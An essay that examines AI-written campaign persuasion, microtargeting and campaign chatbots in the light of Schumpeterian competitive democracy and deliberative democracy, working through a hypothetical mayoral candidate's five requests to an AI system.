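# AI-Written Campaign Persuasion and Microtargeting under Competitive and Deliberative Theories of Democracy

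## What is being asked of the AI: campaign messages, targeting and five test requests

AI campaign persuasion is the use of large language models, AI systems that generate text from written instructions, to write or deliver messages meant to win votes. The practice is already common in the United States. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*, published shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, cites a trade survey in which 83% of campaign strategists and consultants said they regularly use AI at work. Voters mostly noticed AI-generated video. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that sponsors spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in those elections. The analysts it quotes doubted that the ads had been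 pivotal.

A broadcast ad shows every viewer the same message, but a language model can write a different one for each group of voters, or for each voter, and then answer the replies. Whether an AI system should do this when a campaign asks depends partly on what elections are for, which democratic theorists disagree about. Theorists of competitive democracy see it as a method in which leaders gain power by competing for votes. Deliberative democrats hold that political decisions are legitimate when they rest on reasons exchanged among free and equal citizens.

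### How a campaign finds its voters

Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, describe how campaign managers judge every activity by the votes it will bring and what those votes will cost. Part of this is an insider's account, since Nickerson ran experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. Campaigns gain votes through persuasion, which means changing which candidate somebody prefers, and mobilisation, which means getting somebody who already prefers the candidate to the polls. The two need different lists of voters, because a campaign that mobilises its opponent's supporters adds votes for the opponent.

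Targeting is choosing whom to contact. Microtargeting is using data about narrow groups or individuals to choose or write messages for them. Baldwin-Philippi (2019) points out in *Data campaigning* that microtargeting is only one use of data in politics; campaigns also use data to raise money and find volunteers.

In the United States, campaigns start with the voter file, a public list of voters that state officials keep. It contains addresses, dates of birth and often telephone numbers, and it shows whether each person voted in past elections but not whom they voted for. Campaigns add census figures for the neighbourhood, past results for the precinct (a small voting district), and their own records of people, such as who gave money or who keeps opening emails about taxes. They also buy commercial data, though Nickerson and Rogers think that outsiders overestimate its importance. Working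 phone numbers tend to be the most useful purchase. Records of magazine subscriptions and car purchases are expensive, cover few people, and mostly add nothing to a prediction once the analyst knows a person's past behaviour.

Analysts use this material to compute three scores for each voter. A behaviour score is the probability that the person will do something, such as vote or donate. A support score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates the percentage of people with that score who prefer the candidate, so about 70 of every 100 voters who score 70 should be supporters. A voter who scores 50 may be undecided or may have firm views that the data don't reveal. A responsiveness score predicts how much a particular contact will change what the person thinks or does. For persuasion, this is what a campaign most wants to know, but it is difficult to estimate. The campaign then uses the scores to divide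 its list into segments, which are groups of voters it will treat alike.

Responsiveness scores come from message testing. The campaign picks voters at random, sends some of them a message, leaves the rest alone as a control group, and then polls both groups. The attitude shift is the difference between the two groups' average stated opinions, usually measured in points on a 0 to 100 scale. In an invented example, support averages 53 among people who received a leaflet about new apartments and 50 in the control group, a shift of 3 points. Half the sample rent and half own, and the shift is 8 points among renters and minus 2 among owners. The campaign will then send the leaflet to renters but not to owners. Nickerson and Rogers describe it as normal for campaigns to seek out responsive voters and avoid those who are likely to react badly.

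Some campaigns now shorten the procedure by polling simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a company whose platform creates AI agents to represent an area's voters, so that a campaign can ask them about a candidate or test an ad. Its Republican users like it, and it is much faster and cheaper than traditional polling. It is less clear how closely such agents match real voters. Jungherr (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, noted that researchers contested the precision and validity of early attempts at such simulation.

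### From direct mail to databases

Campaigns sorted voters long before they used AI. The conservative copywriter Richard Viguerie built a direct-mail business after Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election, and direct mail gave Republicans a long fundraising advantage. In NonProfit PRO's *Political Direct Marketing 2004* (2004), Viguerie lamented that the Democrats had basically erased that advantage.

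Until this century, most campaigns used rules of thumb to choose which voters to contact. They guessed a person's politics from party registration and how the precinct had voted. They guessed turnout from the last four general elections, and consultants called someone who had voted in two of them a "2 of 4 voter". Nickerson and Rogers report that the use of predictive scores has risen dramatically since 2004. They attribute the late adoption partly to the cost of computing and patchy state records, but perhaps most of all to a shortage of campaign professionals who thought statistically.

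The 2004 presidential race also showed that targeting could change what candidates talked about. The political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields studied the race for their book *The Persuadable Voter*, and Hillygus told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that they were surprised by how many issues the candidates took a stand on and how individualised the messages were. According to a review of the book at Good Authority, wedge issues, which divide a party's own supporters, were almost entirely absent from the mass media but more prominent in direct mail. Voters who followed the race only on television would therefore have missed some of what the candidates were promising. Independents and weak partisans, who were the most likely to defect, were also the most likely to receive this mail.

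By 2012 the databases had grown large. Obama's campaign used a program named Narwhal to merge its digital, field and fundraising data, and ended the election with more than 50 terabytes of data. The conservative organiser Ralph Reed had assembled a list of more than 17 million religious voters from church membership rolls, hunting licences and warranty surveys. A Republican consultant quoted by Slate (2012) dismissed the method as "backward microtargeting".

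Cambridge Analytica is the most famous episode in this history but a poor guide to it. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues recount in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that the British consultancy took data from tens of millions of Facebook users to target political ads, and claimed to know which piece of information would make a given person act as its clients wished. Researchers have since debunked the company's claims. Jungherr finds little indication that campaigns widely used psychological targeting in the Brexit referendum or the 2016 American election, or that it had sizable effects.

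### What a language model changes

Campaigns could cheaply choose which voters to contact long before they could cheaply write a different message for each one. Somebody had to write each new version of a letter if it changed more than a name or street, so a campaign with precise data on 50,000 voters might still send each of them one of four leaflets.

David Kloiber, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Kentucky, removed that limit in 2026. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* describes how he and a friend gathered details about each voter from voter files and web searches, replaced the names with numbers, had an AI application write a letter in Kloiber's style, and then put the names back. Tens of thousands of Democrats received these letters. One letter praised a translator of Greek tragedy for carrying Euripides across two and a half thousand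 years and connected that work to a bill Kloiber planned to file. The computer work cost about $500 in energy, and the whole mailing cost a little under $50,000. If there were 25,000 letters, for example, each cost about two cents in energy to generate and about two dollars in total.

At that price, neither Kloiber nor his friend checked every letter before it went out, and one recipient complained that his letter thanked his wife for her service as a nurse, which she had never been. The letters did not disclose the use of AI, though some people guessed. The translator found hers funny and rather liked it, but went on choosing between two other candidates. Kloiber lost the election and now sells the technology. In a promotional article for Campaigns & Elections, *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, he contrasts it with the older habit of sorting voters into "buckets".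 A parent would hear about schools, a pensioner about the price of drugs and a vet about animal shelters.

Language models can also hold conversations with voters. In 2023, a Pennsylvania candidate became the first to use a conversational AI telephone caller, according to The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). By 2026, the usual medium was the text message. A person usually writes the opening text and the AI system takes over when the voter answers, as NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* explains. The system works from campaign-approved material. It can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, for some clients, try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

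So far, few voters take up the offer. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, the firm Convos messaged more than a million voters for a political committee and had more than 10,000 conversations in just under three weeks, or roughly one per hundred people contacted, according to Deseret News (2026). Another firm told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those continue for ten texts or more, which is between one in 200 and one in 50 of everyone contacted. Both sets of figures come from the vendors. Still, a small share of a large electorate is a lot of people, and a campaign would struggle to find enough volunteers to talk to them all at such length.

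### Choosing recipients, fitting the words, and lying

Writers often use "microtargeting" for two acts that can occur separately. Summerfield and colleagues, for instance, define it as tailoring a message to an individual, while much of what Nickerson and Rogers describe is choosing whom to contact. Below, "tailoring" means changing a message's content to fit its recipient.

Targeting means choosing who receives a message, and tailoring means fitting its content to a particular audience. Kloiber's letters did both, but a campaign can do one without the other. Mailing the same leaflet only to renters is targeting without tailoring. A campaign that writes one page for renters and another for shopkeepers, and puts both on its public website, has tailored the content without choosing who receives it.

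Lying is a separate issue from tailoring. A candidate can lie to the whole city in one speech, or send 50,000 different letters without a false word in any of them. The letter about the nurse was false because of carelessness, not an intent to deceive. Complaints about AI in campaigns tend to mix these issues, and someone who objects to a tailored letter may be objecting to the mistake in it or to the hidden use of AI. An invented case can separate these objections.

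### The mayoral candidate and her five requests

A candidate for mayor proposes to allow apartments near railway stations, lower business rates (the local tax on commercial premises) and introduce a levy to pay for schools. Renters like only the apartments, shopkeepers only the lower rates and parents only the levy, and each group would rather do without the other two policies. The candidate intends to carry out all three, and every statement in her messages is true. Since hardly anybody defends lying to voters, a case with a lie in it would reveal little about targeting.

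Her campaign makes five requests of an AI system.

1. The public speech. The system writes one speech presenting all three policies, which the candidate gives to the whole city.
2. The published versions. The system writes three versions of her programme, each of which leads with the policy that its group likes. The campaign publishes all of them, so anyone can compare them.
3. The private versions. The campaign sends each group its own version privately, and each version leaves out the other two policies.
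4. The personality-fitted messages. The system infers each voter's personality and fears from data, and writes a message to suit them.
5. The chatbot. The system talks with each voter directly, after disclosing that it is an AI working for the candidate, and argues her case against whatever the voter says in reply.

Most of these requests closely resemble current practice. Consultants already use AI to draft speeches, one of them told Deseret News. Kloiber, a vendor, describes the equivalent of the private versions when he promises in his article to help a campaign decide "when to leave a subject untouched". His letters partly resembled the personality-fitted messages, but he based them on people's jobs, neighbourhoods and voting records and did not guess what frightened them. Convos and its competitors sell something like the chatbot. Not all such bots say that they are bots, although North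 Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in the first message.

Each request generally fits the message more closely to the individual than the one before, but other things change too, so the list is not a scale from harmless to harmful. The private versions are out of public view, and each also leaves out two policies that the published version includes. Someone who objects to the private versions might object to either change, since a campaign could publish a leaflet that omits something or privately send one that omits nothing. The chatbot restores some of what the private messages take away, because the voter knows it is a chatbot and can ask about the school levy. But it also takes the campaign's staff out of the exchange, so the voter is the first person to read each sentence. With the first four requests, a person could read the text before any voter did, even if nobody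 bothers to at the scale of Kloiber's mailing.

Defenders of the two theories of democracy are likely to judge this list differently because they look at different things. Summerfield and colleagues mention both deliberation and the struggle among leaders for the popular vote in their brief survey of conceptions of democracy. Someone who starts from the struggle, as Joseph Schumpeter did, will look at the whole contest and ask whether rival candidates can reach the same shopkeepers with their own messages, and whether voters can remove the mayor next time. Someone who starts from deliberation will look at the exchange between the candidate and one shopkeeper, and ask whether she gave him a reason he could weigh and would have given it in the same form with the renters and parents listening. A campaign can meet one standard without meeting the other, since a healthy contest can include many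 poor exchanges, and a candidate can reason scrupulously with every voter in a city where no rival has the money to answer her.

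## Competitive democracy: why rival elites may persuade

The economist Joseph Schumpeter set out the competitive theory in three chapters of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He began by attacking an older view he called the classical doctrine, in which the people decide political questions themselves and elect representatives only to carry out their will. The doctrine assumes that there is a common good, that any normal person can recognise it once somebody has explained it, and that all reasonable people therefore want the same things.

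Schumpeter objected that people differ about ultimate values and that argument can't settle such differences. If one American wants his country to arm itself and fight for what is right all over the world, and another wants it to work out its own problems, neither has made a mistake that a better-informed person could correct. Even people who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, as when people who all want health quarrel over vaccination. If there is no common good on which everyone's wishes converge, there is no common will either.

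Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, reports general agreement that hardly anybody ever held the classical doctrine in quite this form, but notes that Schumpeter drops it after a few paragraphs. Schumpeter then turns to a more realistic idea of the popular will, as the sum of whatever opinions individuals happen to have. He argues that even if every citizen knew exactly what he wanted, a vote might produce something that nobody wanted. His example is Napoleon's settlement with the Catholic Church in 1801 and 1802, which allowed religious worship while upholding the authority of the state. Schumpeter thought that most of the French were content with it, but that neither the anticlericals nor the Catholics could have proposed it, since they could accept a compromise only if somebody imposed it on them.

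So Schumpeter reversed the order, with voters choosing who will govern and the people they choose deciding the issues. He defined the democratic method as one in which would-be leaders win the right to make political decisions through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". Voters can also evict a government, but he thought they normally have no other control over it. In his account, laws are a by-product of the struggle for office, much as shoes are a by-product of the pursuit of profit. Advertising is part of that struggle, and Schumpeter wrote that the parties' slogans, marching tunes and "psycho-technics" "are not accessories" but "of the essence of politics".

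### An argument for persuasion

Schumpeter was describing elections and did not set out to defend campaigners, but his chapters can be used to defend them, roughly as follows.

1. On most political questions, voters have no settled view.
2. Somebody must therefore form their views, and political leaders are the ones who do it.
3. What protects citizens is the contest among leaders and the power to dismiss them, wherever the citizens' opinions came from.
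4. Persuasion by rival leaders is therefore part of the democratic method and no abuse of it.

The claim that voters lack settled views rests on the idea that people give less attention to matters further from their daily lives. Schumpeter thought people were fairly sensible about shoes, houses and their own trades, where they suffer from their mistakes. In national politics, the citizen belongs to "an unworkable committee, the committee of the whole nation", and puts less effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, which has rules, a clear result and immediate consequences for errors. He thought more information wouldn't help much, since even a lawyer who studies his brief closely will read the political facts in his newspaper with none of the same care.

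As Ingham notes, Schumpeter supported these claims with personal impressions and armchair speculation. Later research gives them some support. The political scientist John Zaller, whom Ingham cites, found that the public tends to adopt the view of political elites when they present a clear picture of what should be done. But the most attentive citizens were the most likely to adopt it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inattention exposes people to influence.

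Schumpeter also made exceptions, and the mayoral candidate's programme falls under them. He thought that a grocer could have a defensible opinion about street cleaning, which is within his own experience, and that voters react promptly and rationally, though often short-sightedly, to anything that directly affects their income. No leader has to teach a shopkeeper to want lower business rates. But the shopkeeper may well have no opinion about the whole package, such as whether the lower rates are worth a school levy. A campaign can claim to supply a missing opinion on that question, but hardly on the rates themselves.

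In one sense, leaders have to form public opinion, because somebody has to propose apartments near the stations before anybody can vote on them. Schumpeter observed that groups almost never act except by accepting leadership. A wish such as that of the unemployed for benefits may lie dormant for decades until a politician organises the people who share it and puts it into a programme. Giving voice to an existing wish is a fairly innocent kind of persuasion. But Schumpeter also held that politicians and interest groups can, within very wide limits, create the popular will, using the advertiser's methods of repetition, pleasant association and evasion. He called the result a manufactured will.

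The need for somebody to make proposals doesn't justify those methods. Schumpeter might have answered that the distinction is unreal, because he believed that arguments only register when they connect with ideas people already hold, and that effective political argument "almost inevitably" involves twisting those ideas into shape. He gave no measurements to support this claim about what works. He also didn't think leaders were especially wise. Piano (2018) finds as much disdain in the same book for the abilities of elites as for those of the people, and perhaps more. If leaders shape public opinion because they have the motive and the opportunity, and not because they know better, the defence of persuasion has to rest on the competition between them.

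### The rules of the contest

Schumpeter required "free competition for a free vote", which rules out military insurrection and the use of force to keep rivals from running. Such competition normally brings considerable freedom of discussion and of the press, because anyone may in principle present himself to the electorate. But Schumpeter added that a person is free to compete for leadership in the same sense that he is free to start another textile mill. A candidate without money is still free in this sense, and so presumably is one without access to a good AI system.

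His definition of democracy also includes the political equivalents of unfair and fraudulent business competition, since no actual country would qualify if he excluded them. He saw a continuous range between perfect competition and outright autocracy. Including fraudulent competition undermines the last step of the argument for persuasion. If a fraudulent campaign can be part of the democratic method, then showing that persuasion is part of the method doesn't show that it is acceptable.

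Schumpeter came closest to setting a standard when he listed the conditions under which democracy succeeds. He considered a democracy successful if it keeps going without resorting to undemocratic means and handles problems in ways that politically significant interests can accept in the long run. He thought this required politicians of sufficient quality, a strong professional civil service, and limits on what politicians decide. For example, specialists should settle most of the contents of a criminal code. It also required what he called democratic self-control.

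Of Schumpeter's conditions, self-control bears most on campaigns. Electorates must be able to resist "the offerings of the crook and the crank", or other politicians will have to imitate them. People must let every lawful candidate present his case without disorder, even when he attacks their most cherished ideals. Between elections they must leave politicians alone, and Schumpeter disapproved even of bombarding them with letters and telegrams.

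This is a lot to ask of the typical citizen, who, Schumpeter wrote, "becomes a primitive again" when he enters politics. Schumpeter admitted that the democratic method can't be relied on to produce the habits it needs. He therefore had reason to worry about a style of campaigning that could win elections within his rules while weakening the self-control that keeps those rules working.

### Three later defences

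Later writers kept Schumpeter's definition and gave better reasons for valuing the system it describes. The political scientist Adam Przeworski gave the simplest of these reasons in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). He begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that democracy is the only system in which citizens can get rid of governments without bloodshed. He then asks whether the mere prospect of a change of government could keep the peace, even if voters had no influence on policy.

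Suppose that a coin toss decides who governs. The winners take a share $x$ of whatever there is to divide, which is more than half, and the losers get $1-x$. Let $e$ be the probability that the current incumbents win the next toss, and let $V$ stand for what a party expects from all later rounds. Then the two parties can expect

$$D_W = x + V_W(e,x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_L = (1-x) + V_L(1-e,x).$$

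Each party compares this with $R$, what it could expect from fighting. Both sides keep to the rules if $D_W > R_W$ and $D_L > R_L$. In an invented example, winners get 70 of 100 units each term, losers get 30, and a rebellion would bring either side an average of 45 per term. Losers who accept the result do worse this term, but with a fair coin they can expect an average of 50 in every later term. If future terms count as much as the present one, by the fifth term they can expect to have received more in total than they would have by rebelling. If somebody weights the coin so that the same party wins nine tosses in ten, the other party can expect an average of only 34 in later terms and does better to rebel.

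In a real election, the vote count also shows each side how many people might resist if it cheated, and Przeworski borrows Friedrich Engels' description of ballots as "paper stones". He doesn't claim that elections are always enough to sustain democracy. In his data, democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the legislature, and none had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, the level of Argentina in 1976. Przeworski later keeps to the same idea in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, where he defines a regime as democratic if and only if people are free to choose governments and remove them.

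Przeworski's argument would apply even if governments were chosen by coin toss, with no campaigning. It therefore supports holding elections even where propaganda decides them, but it gives no reason to value the propaganda. It also implies a limit, because if one side's persuasion worked so much better than its rivals' that it always won, the losers would no longer have a reason to wait their turn.

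Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, defended competitive democracy in *Law, Pragmatism and Democracy* on the pragmatic ground that it suits people as they are. According to a book note on the work, he rejected deliberative democracy as unrealistic because people will never be civic-minded or interested enough. *Richard Posner's Democratic Pragmatism* quotes him describing democracy as "a competitive power struggle among members of a political elite" for the votes of the masses. FindLaw's review describes the model as a market in which politicians sell their views and voters buy them.

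Schumpeter had already explained where this comparison between voters and shoppers fails. The picture of the prettiest girl who ever lived, he wrote, will not keep up the sales of a bad cigarette, because smokers find out that it is bad. Voters can't try out a war before they choose it. Körösényi (2011), in *Innovative leadership and the politics of disequilibrium*, adds that Schumpeter was a theorist of leadership, and that his politicians don't behave like firms in the markets of neoclassical economics. Such a leader is more like an entrepreneur who creates demand than a shop that meets it. Posner may still be right that citizens won't deliberate much, which makes a modest theory attractive, but that theory doesn't give voters the protection that shoppers have.

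Ian Shapiro, a political scientist at Yale, expects more from competition. He wants democracy to reduce domination, roughly the illegitimate use of power over other people. According to Princeton University Press' summary of *The State of Democratic Theory*, he considers Schumpeter's account a useful starting point in need of "radical supplementation". In a passage that Ingham quotes, Shapiro says that the threat of losing power disciplines leaders as the threat of bankruptcy disciplines firms, and that competition gives leaders an incentive to respond to more voters than their rivals do. Elsewhere Shapiro dismisses arguments for deliberation as at best a diversion from more serious threats, notably money in politics. He would rather restore competition between two strong parties over the policies they will carry out if they win.

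Ingham doubts that Schumpeter believed in this kind of discipline. He reads Schumpeter as saying that voters control whether leaders stay in office but have no say in what those leaders do there. Shapiro's version is therefore more useful to citizens, but it also demands more of campaigns, since parties can hardly compete over policies that voters don't know about.

### What does the vote control?

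A mayor who can persuade people to want apartments can perhaps also persuade them, four years later, that the apartments were a success. If leaders create the preferences by which voters judge them, it is hard to see what control voters have over them.

Ingham answers that control depends on what a person's will brings about, not on where that will came from. By his definition, the people control policy if officials would enact whatever the people collectively wanted. He imagines an autocrat whose adviser misleads him about how a policy will affect unemployment. The autocrat still controls the policy, which is why the adviser bothers to mislead him, but he may lose control of unemployment. Ingham concedes that an adviser who could make the autocrat want anything at all would be the real ruler. The objection therefore succeeds if some group of leaders has that much power over what voters want.

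Retrospective voting, in which people judge a government by its results, is one reason to think that persuasive leaders remain accountable to voters. A renter doesn't need a theory of housing to notice that her rent has gone up. A mayor who expects voters to punish her for bad results has a reason to avoid them, whatever she can make people believe about policy during a campaign.

Retrospective voting works well for a business rates bill, which arrives soon and is easy to trace to whoever set it. It works less well for rents, which depend on many things besides the mayor. She can always say that they would have risen further without her apartments. Schumpeter thought that the effects of political decisions were usually harder to judge than those of a cigarette, and that a good tactician could survive any number of administrative failures. Przeworski found that presidents who were allowed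 to run again, and did, won two times out of three. He took this as a sign that presidential systems give incumbents too great an advantage, though it could also mean that voters were satisfied. Retrospective voting thus gives citizens some control, always after the fact, over results that they can feel and trace to somebody, but it leaves a lot of policy out of their reach.

Rivalry offers a different protection. Each party may have great influence over its own supporters, but Ingham argues that their efforts may cancel out and leave no party in control of the whole electorate. If a policy is popular only because one party has talked people into it, another party can usually gain by attacking it.

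Ingham also thinks that parties have limited influence even over their own supporters. He cites an experiment by John Bullock in which more Republicans supported expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after reading a false report that their party backed the expansion. Ingham suggests that these voters, who seem to have been manipulated, were treating their party's position as information about whether a policy was conservative. If the party backed a massive expansion of welfare, many of them would stop trusting it as a guide. If he is right, party leaders can mislead their supporters occasionally and on small matters, but can't make them believe anything at all.

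Rivalry between parties can keep any one of them from ruling through the opinions it creates, provided that the parties disagree and voters hear from more than one of them. Ingham accepts that all the major parties together might control opinion if they agreed, but he expects a competitive system to break up such an agreement. He compares the parties to producers who can't fix a price in a competitive market, a comparison that is weaker if Körösényi is right that politics doesn't work like a market. More importantly, when two manipulative campaigns cancel out, nobody controls the voters' opinions, but the voters are no better informed than before.

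Przeworski can concede most of the objection. On his account, voting determines who has to leave office, and removing governments peacefully is valuable even when the reasons for removing them are poor. That is enough to prefer elections to the alternatives, but it doesn't show that voters get the policies they would have wanted without the campaign.

### The five requests

The public speech fits every competitive theorist's understanding of campaigning. The candidate makes one offer to the whole city, her opponents can attack any part of it, and voters know what to blame her for later.

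The published versions raise no difficulty either. Schumpeter compared a party's principles to the brands in a department store, and a store may display different goods in different windows. A rival can read all three versions and tell the shopkeepers about the levy mentioned in the parents' version. If anything, the versions help busy voters find the parts of the programme that concern them.

Competitive theorists differ on the private versions. Schumpeter's definition doesn't exclude them, although he called selective information, even when correct, "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". They are harder to accept on Shapiro's version, because the parties are supposed to compete over what they will do, and each group learns only a third of it. The harm depends largely on whether rivals find out. An opponent who knows about the levy has a strong reason to tell the shopkeepers, and the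 omission may then do little harm. If he doesn't know, competition can't correct the omission. The shopkeepers can still vote the mayor out at the next election, but they will have paid the levy for years by then.

The personality-fitted messages match Schumpeter's description of political advertising as an attempt to "contact the subconscious". His theory permits campaigns to send them, because by a free vote he meant one without force, and he expected leaders to shape what voters want. Rivals can appeal to the same voter's fears, but competition protects voters less here than it does with the other requests. A message that appeals to a woman's fear of crime may promise nothing she could later check, so at the next election she will have little basis for judging whether to trust it. If such messages became common and worked well enough, they might also weaken the self-control on which Schumpeter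 thought democracy depended. His followers would then have a reason to restrict them.

The chatbot is easier to defend. The voter knows which candidate it supports and can raise the rival's arguments, so some of the competition takes place within the conversation. The rival may also run a chatbot, if he can afford one. But the opposing campaign does not see these conversations, so a misleading answer may go uncorrected. Schumpeter would probably have expected few people to use the chatbot, since he thought citizens ignored plentiful information because they had no reason to master it. This fits the Wisconsin court race, where roughly one voter in a hundred responded.

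A competitive democrat therefore has reasons to permit all five requests, though on Shapiro's view the case for permitting the private versions is doubtful. Przeworski's argument gives no reason to recommend any of them, because a coin toss would do as well. Shapiro's argument favours the speech and the published versions, which let voters compare what the candidates would do, and the chatbot if it answers questions about the whole programme. None of these theorists gives a reason to do more than tolerate the personality-fitted messages.

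Even if the competitive theory recommended personality-fitted messages, it would not oblige any particular writer to produce them. Schumpeter compares the freedom to compete for votes to the freedom to start a textile mill, which doesn't oblige anyone to build the looms. A speechwriter who turns down a candidate doesn't restrict that competition as long as the candidate can go elsewhere. The same holds for an AI system and the company that runs it, except that a widely used system would tilt the contest if it wrote for one candidate and refused her opponent the same help. Someone who accepts the competitive theory can therefore let the system refuse to write these messages, but should want it to refuse them to every candidate.

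## Deliberative democracy: reasons, publicity and manipulation

A shopkeeper who votes against the mayor still has to pay her school levy. A competitive democrat can tell him that the election was free and that he can vote against her again. Deliberative democrats think she also owes him a reason for the levy that he could accept as fair, even though he would rather keep the money.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, trace this idea back to fifth-century Athens and credit the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, more than any other theorist, with reviving it. Habermas distinguished two ways of getting others to go along with a plan. In communicative action, a speaker tries to reach an understanding with her listener, and what happens next depends on whether he accepts what she says. In strategic action, she picks whatever words will produce the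 response she wants. A threat is openly strategic. Manipulation, as Habermas used the word, is a concealed kind of strategic action in which the speaker knowingly lets the listener believe that they are both trying to reach an understanding.

A speaker who says in earnest that the city needs a school levy is claiming that this is true, that it is right to propose it, and that she means it. A listener can dispute any of these claims, and the speaker then has to give reasons. Habermas wanted "the unforced force of the better argument" to settle such disputes, and Steiner (2012), in *Force of better argument in deliberation*, places this idea at the core of the deliberative model.

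By this standard, message testing is entirely strategic. A campaign that mails renters a leaflet because it moved them by 8 points in a test would have dropped a sounder argument that moved nobody. But nearly every campaign tests its messages or guesses at what will work, so excluding strategic action from a deliberative democracy would exclude campaigns too. Few deliberative democrats want to go that far. It is more useful for them to ask what they can require of someone who is trying to win.

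### What a campaign message owes its reader

*Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (Cohen 1989) describes an ideal procedure for real institutions to imitate. Its participants are free, bound only by the results of their deliberation and the conditions that make it possible. They must give reasons for their proposals, and proposals succeed or fail on those reasons. Participants are also equal, so money or office doesn't improve anyone's chances. They look for an outcome that everyone finds convincing, and vote if they can't find one. In Cohen's ideal, citizens justify the terms of their association "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Fabienne Peter, *Deliberative Democracy*).

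In this procedure, people may propose something because they want it, but their wanting it doesn't give anyone else a reason to agree. A parent has no reason to support a proposal just because the candidate wants to win or the shopkeepers want lower rates. The shopkeepers would have to offer a reason that a parent could share, such as the harm a row of empty shops does to a neighbourhood.

No election looks like this. Cohen says, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), that he assumed away inequalities of power to present an ideal. He thought that actual arrangements have to give people some confidence that joint reasoning will shape how officials use power, and that gross inequalities undermine this confidence. A race in which only one candidate has a persuasive AI system would be a fair example of such an inequality.

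Gutmann and Thompson bring the ideal closer to ordinary politics. They define deliberative democracy as government in which free and equal citizens and their representatives justify decisions with reasons that are "mutually acceptable and generally accessible". The decisions bind everyone for the present but remain open to challenge. This definition rests on a principle of reciprocity. If you want to impose a law on me, you owe me a reason I can understand, and I owe you the same. The reasons must be public in two senses. People must exchange them in public, and the audience must be able to assess their content, which rules out resting a case on divine revelation alone. Citizens may rely on experts as long as the experts explain the basis of their conclusions and citizens have some independent ground for trusting them.

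Their main example is the American debate before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They don't think it was good deliberation, since each side suspected the other of rationalising and the government relied partly on secret intelligence. But the government had committed itself to specific reasons, notably the threat of weapons of mass destruction, so critics could hold it to account when those reasons failed.

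A happier example is Oregon in the early 1990s, where a state commission ranked medical treatments for poor residents, mainly by cost and benefit. It ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list. The process also made people confront the unfairness of rationing care only for the poor, and the legislature eventually found more money. Gutmann and Thompson admit that the poor were largely missing from the meetings, and it is hard to say how much the discussion achieved and how much the outcry did. Still, a poll on the original list could hardly have led anyone to question the budget behind it.

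Gutmann and Thompson class Schumpeter's competitive struggle among what they call aggregative theories, which count people's preferences without requiring reasons for them. Campaign debate then works more like advertising than argument. The label fits Schumpeter imperfectly, because he thought leaders create many of the preferences that elections count. That makes the deliberative objection more serious, since voters' preferences may have no better justification than the advertising that produced them.

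Gutmann and Thompson's reasoning seems to extend to campaign leaflets, although they wrote about laws and wars. A vote for the candidate helps give her the power to impose all three of her policies, and she asks for that power in her messages. If she will owe the shopkeeper a justification once she is mayor, it would be odd if she could win the office by keeping from him the policy that most needs one.

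Under deliberative theory, a message that asks for a voter's support should give him a reason that bears on what his vote will do. Lower rates are a reason to want a third of the programme, but they don't justify the levy that comes with it. The candidate has to defend the levy too, somewhere he is likely to see it, though not on every leaflet. He should be able to check what she tells him, or see why he should trust whoever vouches for it. The message should also satisfy publicity, meaning that she could make the same appeal openly to everyone without it losing force or legitimacy. He also needs a way to reply, because decisions stay open to challenge.

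A candidate doesn't have to be neutral or make her opponent's case for him. She can appeal to a shopkeeper's interests by telling him, "This will lower your bill." Jane Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, argues against the early Habermas that conflict and self-interest have a legitimate place in an ideal democracy, and that expressing them can even help people understand each other. The candidate doesn't need pure motives either. Gutmann and Thompson say that both sides' partisan motives in the Iraq debate mattered less than the fact that they acted as though they had to justify themselves. This standard is looser than Habermas's distinction, which depends on what the speaker is trying to do, and it is easier to apply to campaigns, where everybody is trying to win.

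### Rhetoric and its uses

A candidate who offered only carefully qualified reasons would probably lose to one who told a good story. Simone Chambers argues in *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* that older critics of rhetoric were wrong to see feeling as the problem. Kant, for example, complained that orators win people over before they can judge, and James Madison feared for the "cool and deliberate sense of the community".

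She draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that a dispassionate tone often disguises self-interest as neutrality. Insisting on that tone also tends to exclude people who speak in a different idiom, usually those with less power. Young added that rhetoric can make speakers attend to the needs of their particular audience, which comes close to a defence of tailoring.

Chambers finds a better objection in Plato. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus delivers a long speech and tries to leave, but the others make him stay and defend it. Plato complained that orators avoid questions and tell the crowd what it likes to hear. He thought democratic politics would always suffer from such speeches, because a large electorate can't cross-examine a speaker as a few friends can.

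Chambers accepts much of this without giving up on mass democracy. She calls rhetoric plebiscitary when the speaker cares more about gaining support than about the merits of the arguments. Deliberative rhetoric also reaches an audience that can't reply, but it makes people think, informs them, or helps them see a question in a new way. Her examples are Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and Al Gore's film about climate change, both of which are emotional.

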